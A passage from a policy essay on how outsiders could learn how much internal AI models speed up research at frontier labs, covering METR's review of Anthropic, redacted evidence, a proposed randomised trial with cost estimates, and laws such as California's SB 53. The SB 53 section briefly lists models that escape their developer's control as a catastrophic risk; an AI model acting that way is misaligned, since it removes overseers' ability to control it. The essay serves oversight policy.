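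Long collaboration can also give an evaluator information that a newcomer wouldn't have. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions that Anthropic had shared some of the non-public evidence behind its February risk report with METR through other joint work. If only METR can interpret that evidence, replacing METR with a more independent organisation would make the review less informed.

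### Who should see the redacted evidence?

Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that McCandlish also defended them on commercial grounds but conceded that they would make the assessment harder for outsiders to verify. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

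Anthropic's reason is serious. If a detail about training methods lets competitors catch up, publishing it could speed up the whole industry, which worries many people who want more transparency. Acharya and Delaney want more oversight of internal models but also want labs to protect those models from rivals and foreign adversaries. METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

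The competitive reason for secrecy applies much better to methods than to results. Competitors could copy a technique, but they would learn little about how to work faster from hearing that labour uplift at Anthropic was 3 instead of 2. Labs may also be more willing to publish than they were in November. METR had seen private measures of pretraining progress, and a month later Anthropic published its own loss curve, though METR may have seen different data.

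Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the assessment at all. Others have suggested ways to let more people see such evidence without publishing it.

Labs could share their internal data with governments. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly publishing only figures for the whole industry. The metrics they suggest include how a company divides its compute and what share of its research spending goes to compute. Industry-wide figures would protect each company's secrets, but they could hide a lab with a much higher uplift than the others. For example, if one lab has an uplift of 4 and four others have 1.5, the average is 2.

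The journalist Kelsey Piper called for a more forceful measure, a subpoena of Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees and thinks Congress should want to see the full METR report and whatever else Amodei and the company know. A subpoena would overcome the main weakness of METR's position, since Anthropic couldn't simply decline. But it would produce documents from only one moment, and members of Congress might leak them or lack the expertise to interpret them. If Congress questioned only the company that had let evaluators in, other labs would have a reason to keep evaluators out. A subpoena would therefore do less harm if it covered all the leading labs.

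A second team of evaluators could also check the first team's work without the redacted evidence becoming public. METR wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. If two organisations saw the same evidence and each published an estimate before talking to the other, readers could see how far the conclusion depended on METR's judgement. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said of the October arrangement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

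### A trial that would measure the gap

None of these arrangements directly compares the same people working with public and internal systems. A lab could make that comparison by running a randomised trial, which an outside organisation could design.

Suppose 30 researchers each list eight tasks they intend to do anyway, 240 in all. The outside organisation randomly assigns each task to one of two conditions. In one, the researcher uses the best released product, with an ordinary customer's scaffold, usage limits and filters. In the other, they use everything the lab has. The gap in task speedup is the typical time with the released product divided by the typical time with the internal system.

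METR's first trial gives an idea of how many tasks this would take. It had 246 tasks, and the width of its confidence interval implies that the logarithm of task time varied with a standard deviation of about 0.62, after adjusting for how long people expected tasks to take. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of G at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

N = (2 × 2.8 × 0.62 / ln G)² tasks.

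The costs below assume that a task takes eight hours with the internal system, that recording each task takes half an hour, and that a researcher's time costs $500 an hour.

| True gap | Tasks needed | Extra working hours | Cost of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,330 | 1,200 | $600,000 |
| 1.25 | 240 | 360 | $180,000 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 190 | $94,000 |

Tasks by the same person tend to resemble each other, and research may vary more than programming, so a real trial might need two or three times as many tasks. Even then, it would cost much less than the $35 million a year for 2,000 chips in the earlier example. In the 240-task trial, each researcher would take part for about two weeks. The lab would probably worry more about slowing down its most important projects while racing competitors than about the cost.

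The lab could find where the gap comes from by testing four conditions, pairing either the released or the internal model with either the public or the internal scaffold. The same 240 tasks would be enough to estimate the average effect of the model and of the scaffold, but not how much a better scaffold adds to a particular model. The lab could also hide from researchers which model they were using within a given scaffold. Some would guess from the model's behaviour, so the trial should ask researchers which model they think they used.

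Chan and colleagues propose a related metric, which compares people working with AI, people working without it and AI working alone. They rate it as moderately feasible because it requires expert participants and standard rules for how people and AI work together. Comparing two AI systems would not require anyone to work without AI, the condition that caused most of the refusals in METR's second trial. Some researchers might still withhold the tasks that the internal system helps with most. The outside organisation could detect this by drawing tasks from the team's existing plans instead of asking researchers to volunteer them.

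Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Researchers know the lab's tools better than the product customers use, which would exaggerate the gap unless they had time to practise. Internal agents have already written much of the lab's code and documentation, which would help with tasks in both conditions and could make the gap look smaller. If a competitor sells the best product, the lab won't want to send that competitor confidential code, so the trial would have to use the lab's own best released model and might overstate the gap.

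Timing single tasks is also a poor way to study people who supervise many agents at once. The trial could instead assign systems at random by week, and have reviewers judge each week's work without knowing which system the researcher had used. This would capture tasks that people attempt only with the better system. But valuing a week's work is harder than timing a task, and an experiment started in one week often produces results in the next.

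No version of the trial would fully capture the effect of how the lab has organised its work, because colleagues, review procedures and meetings would stay the same whichever system a researcher used. Comparing the lab with another company could include differences in organisation, but the staff and the work would differ too.

The result would also depend on when the trial starts, because a lab's lead shrinks when it releases a model. A lab that wanted a low number could start the trial just after a major release. To prevent this, the outside organisation could start a trial a fixed number of weeks after each new model came into wide internal use.

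The trial would measure only the gap, the part of total labour uplift that outsiders currently have to guess. Calculating the total would still require an estimate of how much released products help the same researchers, and any error in that estimate would carry over in full.

The lab should agree in advance to publish the ratio and its confidence interval, whatever they turn out to be. It could keep the tasks, the model and the scaffold secret, so competitors would learn the size of its advantage but not how to copy it. Some labs would refuse even this, because a small advantage might disappoint investors and a large one might attract regulators.

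### What current rules require

Laws could make disclosure depend less on a lab's goodwill, but most current ones require information about catastrophic risk, not the pace of research.

Among the state laws in effect, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest in regulating how AI companies use their own models internally. Its strictest duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

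The law defines catastrophic risk by its consequences, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction, commit serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escape their developer's control, but not research speedup. A company whose research had doubled in speed could say so in its summary, but the law doesn't require this if the company judges the catastrophic risk to be low. The summaries are also confidential, so they would inform California's officials but not the public.

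New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely follows California's law on safety frameworks and internal use. It gives companies 72 hours to report safety incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. It doesn't require them to report research speedup either.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists automating AI research and development among the model capabilities that could contribute to a systemic risk. Before putting one of the most capable models on the EU market, a company must send the AI Office a report describing how the model has been used, including in developing other models.

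That would show officials that staff had used a model for research, but not how much it had sped up their work. The report is also due around the time of release, when a lab's lead over the public is usually about to shrink. The AI Act excludes some models that companies use only for internal processes, so a research model that never reaches customers may not need a report.

In the United States, the federal rules are voluntary. The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These dates implement an accord from September. Neither deadline requires anyone to measure research speedup, but auditors would already have access to company records, so the January standards would be a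 convenient place to add a few figures, such as the date each internal model came into wide use.

Anthropic's scaling policy is the only one of these texts with a threshold for the pace of AI progress, but Anthropic can change the policy, and it doesn't bind other labs.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would make some of this compulsory. Frontier labs would have to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept on-site evaluators, and the government could block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture". Giving evaluators a legal right to be on site would answer Gyges's objection about authority, and they could measure research speedup if the law gave them that job.

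Amodei also proposed that a lab wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would narrow the gap itself. If the wait had applied to Mythos Preview from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using it widely, they could have started using it for model development between 25 April and 25 May. The public got Fable 5 on 9 June, so Anthropic's lead in research use would have been between two and six and a half weeks instead of 15, as long as the company didn't also postpone the public release.
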